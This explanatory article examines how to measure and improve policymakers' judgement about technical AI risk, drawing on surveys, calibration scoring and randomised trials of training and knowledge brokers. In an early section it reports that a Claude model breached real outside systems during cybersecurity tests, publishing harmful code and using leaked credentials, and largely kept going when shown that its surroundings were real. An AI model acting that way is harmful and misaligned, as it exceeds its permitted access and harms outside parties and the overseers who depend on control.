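# What improves policymakers' judgement about technical AI risk

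## Judgement, confidence and how each is measured

Many organisations now teach public officials about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They give briefings, run boot camps and simulated crises, demonstrate what AI models can do, and place technically trained fellows in government offices. Most hope to improve officials' judgement, but few check whether officials make better decisions afterwards. Judgement here means how well a person's beliefs and choices fit the evidence and that person's own goals, while confidence means how able or sure a person says they are. Researchers in health, development and legislative policy have tested similar teaching for longer, sometimes in controlled trials, and their results are a guide to how well AI programmes might work.

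Officials must decide whether to require outside testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), whether to make companies report incidents, and whether to limit the training of more powerful models. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of service. They broadly favoured guardrails on AI but had little confidence that institutions could deliver them. Asked whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, 26% thought it difficult or impossible, and 48% thought it depended entirely on implementation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the survey. The survey targeted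 people with significant experience, so its figures do not describe officials in general.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is the larger survey of ordinary elected officials, but its data are now old. It drew random samples from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents, and received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Across both waves, 54% of officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, while 34% thought it likely.

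More recent evidence on legislators is thin. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll that 40 Ohio legislators answered. 20% of the Democrats and 24% of the Republicans, about nine people in total, were undecided about which level of government should regulate AI. A legislator can understand AI well and still be undecided on that question.

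The 54% figure also needs careful reading, because it measures confidence. Hatz and colleagues asked officials how far they agreed that "I would feel adequately informed to do so" if they had to decide about AI. Some officials may have known much more or much less than their answers suggested. If a course cut the share who felt uninformed from 54% to 30%, that would show that officials felt better prepared, but not that their knowledge had improved.

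### What technical AI risk covers

Technical AI risk is the chance of serious harm from how AI systems behave, fail or are misused, where judging that chance takes some understanding of the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), synthesises the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, under a mandate from the nations at the Bletchley AI summit. In the summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the risks fall into three categories. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, manipulation and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable performance and possible loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Judging much of this last category takes economics or political theory more than technical knowledge. The boundary of technical AI risk is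 loose, but it clearly includes the risk an official must judge when weighing a claim that a model is safe to release.

One incident from 2026 shows why the technical part matters. In September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In July Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models apparently mistook the real internet for a simulation. By September its researchers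 had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Isolating test environments would be enough if the fault lay only in the set-up, but if it also lay in the model, the model would need correcting too, and a regulator would want both tested.

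### From attendance to outcome

A programme for officials does good only if several steps succeed in turn. Take a two-day course for legislative staff, held shortly before a vote on a bill that would make AI developers report serious incidents. Staff must attend, find the course worth their time, learn something, gain enough confidence to use it, and form beliefs that bear on the bill. Somebody must then decide differently, and that decision must lead to a better outcome. Early steps such as attendance are easy to measure, but the organisers care about the later ones.

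Attendance mostly shows who was already interested. Feedback forms measure satisfaction, and a lively speaker will score well on them even if half the audience leaves with the wrong idea. A knowledge test is better, but if it is given on the last afternoon of a course, it doesn't show what people will remember later. A person can also define "loss of control" correctly without being able to spot a weak argument about it.

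Confidence can change independently of knowledge, or in the opposite direction. *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* (Williamson, Barker and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at six Sydney health agencies in which staff became more confident in their research skills, with no significant change in how much they appraised research. A course can also give people good reason to be less confident, for example by teaching them how poorly pre-release tests predict a model's later behaviour, and a questionnaire on confidence would then record the course as a failure.

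Beliefs do not determine decisions either, since people with the same beliefs may want different things. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials had fairly similar expectations about the effects of AI but differed much more over what government should do about it. An official who changes their mind may still have to follow a party leader or stay within a budget. The course can also affect a decision without changing any beliefs. For example, a staff member who already favoured incident reporting may pick up some usable drafting language and change the bill.

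The last step depends on institutions and on luck. A reporting law does little if no office reads the reports, and the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed saw no institutional mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control. A single outcome is also not enough to judge the decision behind it, because luck can make a reckless choice harmless or a sensible precaution unnecessary.

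### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking whether people's confidence is justified requires a more exact question than "do you feel informed?", so researchers usually ask for probabilities. A person is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. On a yes/no question, the person picks an answer and states how likely it is to be right, from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. Their average confidence minus the share of answers they got right is a simple measure of overconfidence.

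Suppose officials answer a set of yes/no questions about AI before and after a course. Before the course, their average confidence is 60% and they get 55% right, so they are overconfident by 5 percentage points. Afterwards, their average confidence is 85% and they get 60% right. They know slightly more, but their overconfidence has grown to 25 points. An organiser who measured only knowledge or only confidence would report a success and miss the increase in overconfidence.

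The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is each stated probability and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, which is a convenient baseline for having no knowledge.

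Suppose each official in the example states the average confidence on every question. If c is that confidence and a is the share of correct answers, the score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is the penalty for bad calibration, and the second is the uncertainty that remains because the officials cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Before the course the score is 0.0025 + 0.2475 = 0.25. Afterwards it is 0.0625 + 0.24, or about 0.30. The officials know more after the course, but their forecasts are worse than if they had flipped a coin for each answer and stated 50% confidence, which would score 0.25. With the same knowledge and 60% confidence, they would have scored 0.24.

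A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the events on a list occur, someone who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who correctly sorts the list into two equal halves, one with a 10% chance and one with a 50% chance, is just as well calibrated but scores 0.17. Organisers of forecasting tournaments use the Brier score partly because it improves when forecasters sort events this way.

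Overconfidence does practical harm largely because it leads officials to ask fewer questions. A committee member who is 60% sure that a company's safety test was adequate will probably want a second opinion, but the same member may sign off without one if they are 85% sure.

### Changed decisions and better ones

A programme may change a decision, bring it closer to the teacher's view, or make it better. Evaluators can easily report one of these effects as if it were another, because the first two are much easier to observe than the third.

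Suppose an expert briefed legislators on the Claude incidents in early August 2026, relying on Anthropic's July account. One legislator had planned to ask for outside testing of how models behave, but after the briefing asked only for rules on isolating test environments. The briefing had changed the legislator's decision and moved it towards the expert's view. Within weeks, Anthropic withdrew the interpretation behind that decision and conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what the models wrote. The expert was honest and up to date, but a better briefing would have pointed out how weak that kind of evidence was.

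The people who teach policymakers about AI risk also have interests in how AI is regulated. Some programmes come from groups that campaign for limits on AI, and some of the available experts work for the companies that officials would regulate. Cybersecurity Dive reported a worry among national security practitioners that the US government's dependence on industry expertise leaves it open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. A policymaker's agreement with a teacher is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, whichever side the teacher is on.

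Measures of research use have the same problem. Williamson and colleagues distinguish conceptual use (to understand an issue), instrumental use (to develop the content of a policy), tactical use (to persuade others) and imposed use (to meet an organisation's requirements). An official who cites more studies after a course may be thinking harder about the bill, or may just have more support for a position settled months earlier, and we can't tell which by counting citations.

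Scoring whether a decision is better is difficult because experts disagree widely about the risk itself. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. No evaluator can mark an official wrong for saying 20%, but evaluators can still score four things.

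Factual accuracy is the most straightforward measure. A claim about whether Claude Mythos 5 had internet access during its test can be checked against the record, whatever the long-run risk. Calibration can be scored on questions that resolve within months, such as whether a particular company will disclose another incident by a set date. Skill on such questions may not carry over to risks that play out over decades, but there is little reason to trust an official's forecasts for 2040 if they are badly overconfident about next spring.

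Sensitivity to the strength of evidence takes more work to measure and is probably closest to what a course should teach. Suppose an official initially believes there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. This starting belief is called the prior. A test then gives a result that is four times as likely with the flaw as without it. By the rules of probability, the official should update to 50%. If the result is only 1.2 times as likely with the flaw, the official should update to about 23%. An evaluator can randomly assign officials to see either strong or weak evidence. If both groups change their beliefs by the same amount, they are responding to the presentation rather than to the strength of the evidence.

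Consistency can be checked without an agreed answer. The chance of losing control of an AI system by 2030 cannot exceed the chance of losing it by 2036, so an official who gives the larger number to the earlier date has made a mistake. Officials' policy positions can also be checked against their goals. In the same survey, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Anyone in that group who opposed every measure to reduce the risk would need another reason, such as a belief that none of the measures would work. A person can be consistent and still be wrong, so these checks can reveal errors but can't show that someone's judgement is good.

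### How trials separate a programme from everything else

Hatz and colleagues found that support for government regulation of AI rose significantly between their two survey waves, most of all among Republican officials, a majority of whom came to support it. ChatGPT was released between the waves, but the researchers could not rule out other influences. If someone had run a national course for local officials in early 2023, a before-and-after survey would have made the whole rise look like an effect of the course.

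A control group solves this: similar people who live through the same news but do not receive the programme, or do not receive it yet. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to the two groups by lot, so that the keenest officials do not all end up in the course. Because colleagues talk to each other, researchers often assign whole agencies instead of individuals. If every agency insists on taking part, they can draw lots for the starting dates and compare agencies that have begun with those still waiting, which is called a stepped-wedge trial. Randomised trials have been rare. Williamson and colleagues cite a review of 22 evaluations, published between 2001 and 2016, of ways to increase policymakers' use of research, and only three had a randomised control group.

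Researchers often express the result as a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If trained officials average 66 on a test, the control group averages 62 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.4. Effect sizes allow comparison between studies that used different tests, but they do not show whether a test measured anything important. Small trials have wide margins of error, so when a trial with six agencies finds no statistically significant change, the programme may have had no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one.

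Randomisation does not remove demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Officials who have just spent two days with an organisation worried about AI can guess which answers would please it, while the control group has no such hint. Evaluators can reduce the problem by having someone unconnected with the course ask the questions some months later, or by giving the control group a course of equal length on another subject. They can also watch what officials do, such as whether a committee asks a company for its test results when nobody from the course is present.

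## Training and knowledge brokers in health agencies: trials in Sydney and Canada

Health researchers have tested two common ways of getting officials to use evidence. Capacity-building gives officials training and organisational support to find, appraise and apply research. A knowledge broker is a person who connects officials with research and helps them use it. A trial in Sydney tested a year of capacity-building, and a trial in Canada compared a broker with a series of emails. Both trials dealt with subjects the agencies already worked on and followed the agencies for more than a year, so they are a fairly favourable test of whether such help changes what officials do.

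### A year of training in Sydney

SPIRIT (Supporting Policy In health with evidence from Research: an Intervention Trial) is the Sydney trial in which Williamson and colleagues found that staff became more confident but did not appraise research significantly more. It ran from October 2012 to December 2015. The researchers found 16 health agencies in the city with enough policy staff, ranked them by size and by how far they focused on health, and invited the top six, all of which accepted. *Policymakers’ experience of a capacity-building intervention*, an evaluation of how the programme ran, reports that every chief executive signed an agreement to take part and named a staff member to coordinate the work. The agencies also had a long relationship with the Sax Institute, which ran the programme, so other agencies might have been less willing to take part.

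Each agency's year began with an audit, in which leaders saw how their staff had answered a survey about research and set goals from the results. In one agency, 46% of staff were confident that they could appraise research and 29% that they could evaluate a policy or programme, so its leaders chose to work on both. Each agency then received about one activity a month. These included forums for leaders, one with a former head of the Australian Public Service, and a symposium for all staff. Staff could also attend three two-hour skills sessions and three exchanges with researchers on topics the agency had picked. Leaders sent staff four emails on the value of research. Each agency also tried a service, such as a commissioned rapid review of the evidence on a policy question.

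The sessions were practical. Four of the six agencies asked for one on appraising research. It taught staff how to tell whether a review of many studies is reliable and whether its findings apply to their own work, rather than how to dissect a scientific paper.

The organisers delivered all 14 planned activities in every agency, and all 52 workshops covered their planned content at least moderately well. Weak results would therefore be hard to attribute to poor delivery. However, individual staff received less than the full programme, attending three or four workshops on average.

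### How the stepped-wedge design worked

All six agencies would get the programme, so the researchers randomly assigned only the starting dates. Two agencies began in each of three consecutive six-month periods. The researchers surveyed all six agencies at the same time, in six rounds spaced six months apart.

Two of the six agencies had begun the programme by the second round, and four had begun by the third. The design is called a stepped wedge because the agencies that have begun form that shape on a chart with time running from left to right. Staggering the starts separates the programme's effect from that of other events. A new health minister or a government drive for evidence-based policy would reach all six agencies at once, whereas an effect of the programme should appear in each pair after that pair starts.

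The design also lets researchers compare each agency with its own past, which was useful here because the agencies differed so much. In one agency, 34% of staff said that evaluation of policies was usually or always expected, compared with 93% in another.

The drawback is that all six agencies had begun the programme by the fourth round, so no agencies were still waiting for comparison. The later measurements therefore depend on statistical assumptions about how scores would have changed without the programme.

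### What staff said and what changed

On the feedback forms, 98% of the staff who responded called their workshop interesting and 99% thought the presenter had the right knowledge and skills. Of 341 respondents, 325 (95%) said they were likely to use the material in their work.

The survey rounds gave a different result. The table shows staff's average answers before and after the programme, and the effect that Williamson and colleagues estimated after adjusting for changes over time.

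| What staff reported | Before | After | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in using research (7 to 35) | 23.1 | 24.6 | +1.58 (0.12 to 3.05) |
| Appraising research (0 to 3) | 1.74 | 2.55 | +0.07 (−0.43 to 0.57) |
| Contact with researchers (6 to 24) | 12.4 | 12.6 | −0.08 (−1.70 to 1.54) |
| Instrumental use, to develop policy | 77% | 89% | odds × 0.94 (0.23 to 3.89) |
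| Tactical use, to persuade others | 59% | 86% | odds × 5.03 (1.46 to 17.39) |

Confidence rose by 1.58 points on a scale that adds up the answers to seven questions. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.03), meaning a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the programme had no effect. But it was small, at less than a quarter of a point per question, or about a quarter of a standard deviation overall.

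The row on appraising research shows why the control comparison matters. Staff reported appraising research much more after the programme than before it, so an evaluation without a comparison group of agencies still waiting to start would have reported a large success. But reported appraisal was rising over those years whether or not an agency had started. When the researchers compared agencies at the same dates, they could attribute almost none of the increase to the programme. Contact with researchers did not change significantly either, even though the programme had brought researchers into every agency three times. Overall research use did not increase significantly.

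Staff reported all these figures themselves, and only 56% of those eligible answered the survey. Nobody tested whether staff could tell a strong study from a weak one.

Only tactical use, which means using research to persuade others, rose significantly. Before the programme, 59% of staff said they had used research this way. The estimated fivefold increase in the odds would raise that to about 88%. The two ends of the interval correspond to roughly 68% and 96%, so the true effect could be modest or could leave nearly all staff using research this way.

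Williamson and colleagues defend the tactical use of research. They argue that officials have to win over their superiors and outside groups, and that even a good policy will fail if it persuades nobody. That is fair, but the survey did not record whether staff had reached their position before or after they read the research.

The researchers had also built a measure closer to decisions, which scored the use of research in particular policy documents, based on supporting records and interviews with the people who had worked on them. They had planned to score four documents per agency in each round, but a policy document can take more than a year to develop. A document that appeared six months after the first workshop might rest on choices made long before the workshop, and one that the workshops had shaped might appear only after the last survey round. The researchers concluded that the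 measure could not reliably detect change within the trial. Anyone who evaluates a course by looking at legislation will have the same problem unless they can follow the bills for several years.

### A more hopeful reading

Williamson and colleagues are more optimistic about their results than this account suggests. They point out that real gains could easily miss statistical significance with only six agencies. They also report that 18 of their 20 measures moved in the hoped-for direction. They conclude that small but worthwhile gains are likely and larger ones possible.

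Their tables support a count of 17, because they show an odds ratio for instrumental use slightly below one, while the text describes it as above one. The correction matters little. If the 20 measures were independent coin tosses, 17 or more would land heads only about once in 800 attempts, which seems like strong evidence of a general improvement.

But the measures were far from independent. Thirteen came from a single survey of staff, and seven from an interview with one senior person in each agency. Someone who has warmed to research, or wants to please the people who spent a year training them, may give slightly higher answers to every question. The tally also ignores the size of each change, so a rise of 0.01 on a three-point scale counts as much as the rise in confidence. The tally is mainly evidence that people in the agencies gave a more favourable account of research use once the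 programme had started.

The better evidence for optimism is that senior staff reported that their agencies had significantly more systems to support research use, especially staff training (p = 0.002) and links with researchers (p = 0.01). The researchers did not count SPIRIT's own sessions as training, so this suggests that agencies had begun to provide some themselves. Testing 20 measures at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false positive. The result on staff training still passes a strict correction for this, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025, but the results on confidence and tactical use do not.

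The small number of agencies also makes the null results weak evidence that the programme failed. The interval for appraising research includes an improvement of nearly half a standard deviation, and the interval for instrumental use runs from a steep fall to a large rise. The researchers had not expected three two-hour sessions to build much skill on their own, and had mainly hoped to start a conversation inside each agency.

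A later American evaluation of more intensive training also found that it improved skills more than use of evidence. Brownson and colleagues (2017) gave health officials in six states several days of training with follow-up support, and compared them with officials in six other states. Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) recalculated the results on a common scale in *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making*. Trained officials did better on a measure of gaps in their skills, by 0.33 standard deviations, but their reported use of evidence rose by only 0.10, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.26. Nduku and colleagues judged the study to be at high risk of bias, so it adds only modest support.

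### Emails and a broker in Canada

Counting the programmes an agency runs measures its decisions more directly than asking staff about their habits. Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) counted programmes in Canadian public health departments for *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*. Every province and territory required its departments to promote healthy body weight in children, so all the departments had decisions to make on the subject. The researchers invited all 141 departments, and 108 took part. They randomly assigned 36 to each of three groups for 2005.

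All the departments could use a free online registry of systematic reviews, which are studies that gather and assess the research on a question. The registry held seven suitable reviews on healthy weight in children, with short summaries written for programme managers. The registry group received nothing more. The email group also received seven weekly emails, each linking to one of the reviews and its summary. The broker group had the registry, the emails and a knowledge broker.

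One full-time broker served 30 English-speaking departments, and another worked one day a week with six French-speaking ones. Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues (2009), in *A description of a knowledge broker role*, explain that a broker should help researchers and officials understand each other's goals and cultures, and help officials find, assess and apply research. In this trial the brokers contacted each department at least once a month, offered it a visit of a day or two, and invited it to a regional workshop. They also joined planning sessions in many departments. About 15% of the departments never engaged with their broker, and another 15% engaged only to a limited extent.

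For the main outcome, one person in each department was asked by telephone to rate, from one to seven, how far research evidence had been considered in a recent decision about healthy weight. The researchers suspected that this question was not ideal, so they added a more concrete one. They listed 11 policies and programme features that the reviews supported, such as setting goals for individuals or pressing schools to hold more physical activity classes, and asked which of them the department had in place.

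The changes in each group, worked out from the estimates of Dobbins and colleagues, were as follows.

| Group | Rating of research use (1 to 7) | Evidence-based programmes (out of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | 5.43 to 6.17 | 6.50 to 6.22 |
| Registry and emails | 5.61 to 5.93 | 5.49 to 6.88 |
| Registry, emails and broker | 5.45 to 6.10 | 6.53 to 6.06 |

The ratings rose in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly. The registry group's rating rose most, although the researchers did not know whether its members had opened the registry, and its number of programmes fell slightly. The departments reported taking more account of research but were not running more programmes. Dobbins and colleagues think the question was too vague to draw reliable answers.

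On the more concrete measure, the email group gained 1.67 more programmes than the registry group, with an interval from 0.37 to 2.97. Nduku and colleagues convert this to 0.66 standard deviations, a large effect for seven emails. By their calculation, the broker group did slightly worse than the registry group on both outcomes, by 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations, but neither difference was significant.

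The gain from the emails may be smaller than it looks. The email group happened to start with about one programme fewer than the others, and groups that start low by chance tend to rise anyway. At the end of the trial, it was ahead of the registry group by only about 0.7 of a programme. An analysis that adjusted for the different starting points would put the gain between 0.7 and 1.67 programmes.

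Another weakness is that the count relied on one respondent in each department, who often knew little about what other teams were doing. In 30% of departments, a different person answered at the end. The researchers had also drawn their list of 11 programmes from the same reviews that the emails pointed to, and each email included a reminder that it was part of a trial. Some readers may have learned to recognise the right answers, or felt some pressure to give them, without any change in their department's work.

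The broker group's results count against that explanation, because its members received the same emails and did not report more programmes. The results also cast doubt on the emails' effect, since emails that prompted departments to adopt new programmes should have done so in the broker group too. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker's wider help diluted the message, or that building skills took time and delayed decisions. Chance may also have made the emails look more effective than they were. The trial's results don't show which of these explanations is right.

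The result is still worth taking seriously because this trial was the only one of the five randomised trials in the review *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health* to find a significant difference in practice between groups. The emails were also cheap, and they gave the person responsible for the decision material on that exact subject. The same approach would be easy to try with officials working on AI, but the result would be harder to score. Dobbins and colleagues could count good decisions because several sound reviews agreed on what helps children. Experts on AI risk have no comparable list of proven measures.

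### Where the broker seemed to help

The broker's average effect was close to zero, but Dobbins and colleagues found that it seemed to depend on research culture, meaning how highly a department valued research in its decisions. Respondents rated this from one to seven. For a department with a fairly low rating of four, the researchers' model predicted that a broker would increase the number of evidence-based programmes by more than emails alone would. For a department with a rating of six, it predicted that emails alone would increase the number greatly and that a broker would reduce it.

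This may be because departments that rarely use research need somebody to show them how, while those that already value it need only the right paper at the right time. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that departments with a strong research culture either saw little use for the broker or were led by the broker to reconsider decisions they had already made. If the second explanation is right, a fall in the number of programmes is not necessarily harmful, because a department might have dropped a programme that had worked elsewhere but did not suit its own district.

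The pattern is somewhat credible because the researchers planned from the start to test whether research culture mattered. But they predicted that departments with a weak research culture would benefit less. The results for the emails fitted that prediction and the results for the broker contradicted it. The researchers therefore explained the broker's results only after seeing them, and people can usually find a plausible explanation for a result in either direction.

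The statistical evidence that the broker did harm is also weaker than it first appears. The p-value of 0.03 is for the whole pattern across three groups, and much of that pattern could come from the emails working better in some departments than in others. It does not show that the broker did significant harm where research culture was strong. Only 29 departments in the broker group completed the final survey, so splitting them evenly by research culture leaves about 15 in each half. The apparent harm could come from a few departments that dropped several programmes, or whose new respondent had not heard of the programmes.

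The researchers also examined other characteristics, including whether departments expected staff to use research. They saw similar trends, but these add little independent support because the answers came from the same respondents. Each extra test also raises the chance of a false positive. Five independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 23% chance of producing at least one if there are no real effects.

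The idea that brokers help most in departments with a weak research culture is therefore reasonable to test again, but it is too uncertain to justify sending brokers only to those departments.

### What later studies of brokers found

Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers*, searched for every study of brokers in health settings up to November 2014. They found 22, of which eight reported on changes in knowledge, skills or practice. Only two met their standard for rigour. One was the Canadian trial. The other, by Russell and colleagues, followed physiotherapists who worked with a broker for six months. The physiotherapists reported knowing more about four clinical assessment tools and using three of them more often, and the gains were still there a year later. A strong research culture predicted more use of one of the tools,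 whereas in the Canadian trial the broker seemed to help most where that culture was weak.

The two studies are hard to compare. Russell's brokers worked inside the clinics, while the Canadian brokers came from outside. Learning to use a named assessment tool is much simpler than changing how a public health department chooses its programmes. Russell and colleagues also relied on the physiotherapists' self-report questionnaires from before and after the intervention.

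Most of the other studies could not separate the broker's effect from participants' enthusiasm. In one, at three public health departments, staff who worked closely with a broker improved their knowledge and skills, but staff who choose to do so are probably keener than their colleagues to begin with. *Building capacity for evidence-informed decision making in Canadian public health* (Dobbins, Traynor and Greco, 2015) used a better measure of skill, assessing staff in person instead of asking them to rate themselves, but it too reported case studies of three departments, without a control group.

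The strongest later test measured decisions directly. *Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination for influencing healthcare resource allocation* (Sarkies, Robins and colleagues, 2021) examined how hospitals in Australia and New Zealand staffed their wards at weekends. Research had found that weekend therapy, such as physiotherapy, shortened patients' stays in rehabilitation units, but its benefits on medical and surgical wards were less clear. The researchers therefore recommended more weekend therapy in rehabilitation units and almost none on medical and surgical wards. They randomly assigned 45 hospitals or hospital networks to three groups. One group received nothing new, another received the written recommendations, and the third received the recommendations and support from a broker through webinars, telephone calls and emails. A year later the researchers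 measured how much weekend therapy the hospitals were providing.

No organisation in the usual-practice or broker groups had moved into line with the recommendations. Three of those that received only the document had moved partly into line. None of the differences was significant, but the comparison between organisations was too small to show much, since the researchers had wanted 25 in each group and had 14 to 16. Eight of the 14 in the broker group were also already partly in line at the start, which left fewer that could improve. The comparison between individual wards is a little more informative. Among wards with complete data, the odds of following the recommendations were 0.78 times as high with a broker as without one (interval 0.48 to 1.28). A large benefit therefore looks unlikely, although many wards had missing data.

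Managers made only limited use of the broker. Most organisations attended one or two sessions, and only two of the 14 took part in more than two webinars. Two others never engaged and gave no reason. Managers most often stayed away because they wanted to make the decision internally. They welcomed the advice to add weekend therapy in rehabilitation units, which fitted what they already believed, but were much less receptive to cutting it on other wards. Earlier research had found that therapists saw such cuts as a threat to their professional identity. Officials may react the same way to an outside adviser on AI risk if their agency has already committed to a policy.

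Other forms of personal help have done no better in trials. Minian, Ahad and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of generic emails versus a remote knowledge broker*, wanted staff at Canadian stop-smoking clinics to also give patients material on managing their mood. Sarkies and colleagues report that a remote broker was no more effective at this than generic emails. In England, Wilson and colleagues (2017) tested a service that wrote evidence briefings on request for local health commissioners, the bodies that buy care for their area. Nduku and colleagues calculate that it had no positive effect on the organisations' perceived ability to use research, though the study covered only nine organisations and had a high risk of bias.

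Sarkies and colleagues suggest that brokers may need to work inside an organisation, where they can build on existing relationships and staff do not see them as outsiders. That would fit the better results among physiotherapists. Internal brokers would cost more, however, and none of these trials compared them with external ones.

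## Training that changed decisions: Pakistani civil servants and American judges

In Sydney and Canada, researchers detected little change in officials' decisions after a year of help. Two more intensive courses had larger effects. One taught statistics to recruits at Pakistan's civil service academy, and researchers tested it in a randomised trial. The other, which ran for more than twenty years, taught economics to US federal judges, and researchers later compared the judges' rulings before and after they attended. Both groups decided differently after their courses, but the case that their decisions improved is stronger for the recruits than for the judges.

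### A lottery between two books

The participants in the Pakistani trial were new recruits, about 27 years old on average, although Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, call them "deputy ministers" and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as well into their careers. Some 15,000 people sit the entrance exam each year and about 200 get in. Their later jobs include making policy and advising cabinet ministers. The recruits were very able and had few past decisions to defend, so the results may not carry over to a committee chair with thirty years of settled views.

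In October 2020 the researchers asked each recruit to choose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to econometrics, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book. Econometrics is the set of statistical methods that economists use to tell causes from correlations. A lottery then assigned the books, with a 60% chance of receiving the econometrics book for recruits who had chosen it and a 15% chance for those who had chosen the self-help book. Recruits keen on econometrics were therefore more likely to receive the econometrics book, so the researchers adjusted for each recruit's choice.

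The lottery also let them check whether the course worked only on people who wanted it. They found no significant difference in its effects between recruits who had asked for econometrics and those who had not, but a trial of about 200 people could easily miss a real difference.

The work was compulsory. Each recruit wrote one essay of about 1,500 words summarising the book and another on how to apply it in their job. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and recruits' overall results there affect their later postings. The recruits who wrote the best essays won shields and shopping vouchers worth up to $150. In March 2021 the winners presented their essays online, and the recruits then watched a half-hour lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it. The self-help group did the same with its own book, so extra attention or prizes cannot explain a difference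 between the groups.

### Exam scores and willingness to pay

Four to six months after the workshop, the recruits took the academy's regular exams. The econometrics group scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher than the self-help group in public policy and 0.8 higher in research methods. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.8 would put the average trained recruit above 79% of the self-help group. Teamwork scores did not change.

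The academy would have held these exams anyway, so the recruits had no reason to answer with the researchers in mind. However, the exams were close to what the course had taught. The research methods course covered hypothesis testing, regression and randomised trials, so a book on those subjects was likely to help. Still, the exams tested what people could do, whereas the Sydney trial relied on staff's own reports.

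In May 2021 the researchers asked recruits how much they would pay for three kinds of information before choosing between two school projects. The table shows how much public money they were willing to spend, in Pakistani rupees.

| Information | Average in self-help group | Effect of econometrics training |
|---|---|---|
| A randomised trial | 225,000 | +757,000 |
| Correlational data | 110,000 | −54,000 |
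| Advice from a senior official | 168,000 | +10,000 (not significant) |

Trained recruits offered over four times as much for a trial and about half as much for correlational data, here a comparison of schools that happened to have each project. They had learned to distinguish the two rather than just to value data more.

The amounts mean little, because nobody had to pay. The self-help group's average offer for a trial rose from 225,000 to 929,000 rupees within the same questionnaire, after its members read one trial's results. The question about correlational data was also flawed because it included the findings, so a careful reader had little reason to pay for the data.

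### The deworming choice

The most important result came from the same questionnaire, which had eight questions and took about five minutes. It asked recruits to imagine running Kuchlak, a poor town in Balochistan, with enough money either to deworm schoolchildren or to put computer labs in schools. Officials of similar rank faced that choice at the time. Recruits first estimated how much deworming raises children's hourly earnings 20 years later. Both groups guessed about 5% on average. Recruits next chose a project, read that a randomised trial had found a 13% rise, then estimated and chose again.

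The share of trained recruits choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The self-help group hardly changed on average. A few of its members shifted their estimates away from the trial's finding, and others overshot it.

The book taught methods and had no chapter on deworming. Both groups began with the same average belief and read the same finding, so the training seems to have changed how recruits responded to new evidence. Most course evaluations can show only that people moved closer to their teachers' beliefs.

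The researchers also found that only recruits whose prior was below 13% switched to deworming. These recruits learned from the trial that deworming worked better than they had thought. A recruit who had expected a 20% rise learned that it worked less well, and so had no new reason to choose it. If the course had just taught people to favour any project with a trial behind it, recruits with high priors should have switched too. But the average guess was 5%, so probably few recruits started above 13%, and the lack of switching among them is fairly weak evidence against that explanation.

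The flawed question about correlational data may explain why the self-help group did not change its mind. Everyone had read in it that local schools with computer labs had 15% higher incomes, against 5% for schools with deworming. Someone who treats all figures alike would compare 15% for computers with the trial's 13% for deworming, and stay with computers. A trained recruit would suspect that richer schools are more likely to get computer labs, and would trust the trial more. If so, the course taught a real skill, but the untrained recruits were less stubborn than they look. Officials also do not always need a course to act on good evidence, since Brazilian mayors have changed policy after just hearing research findings.

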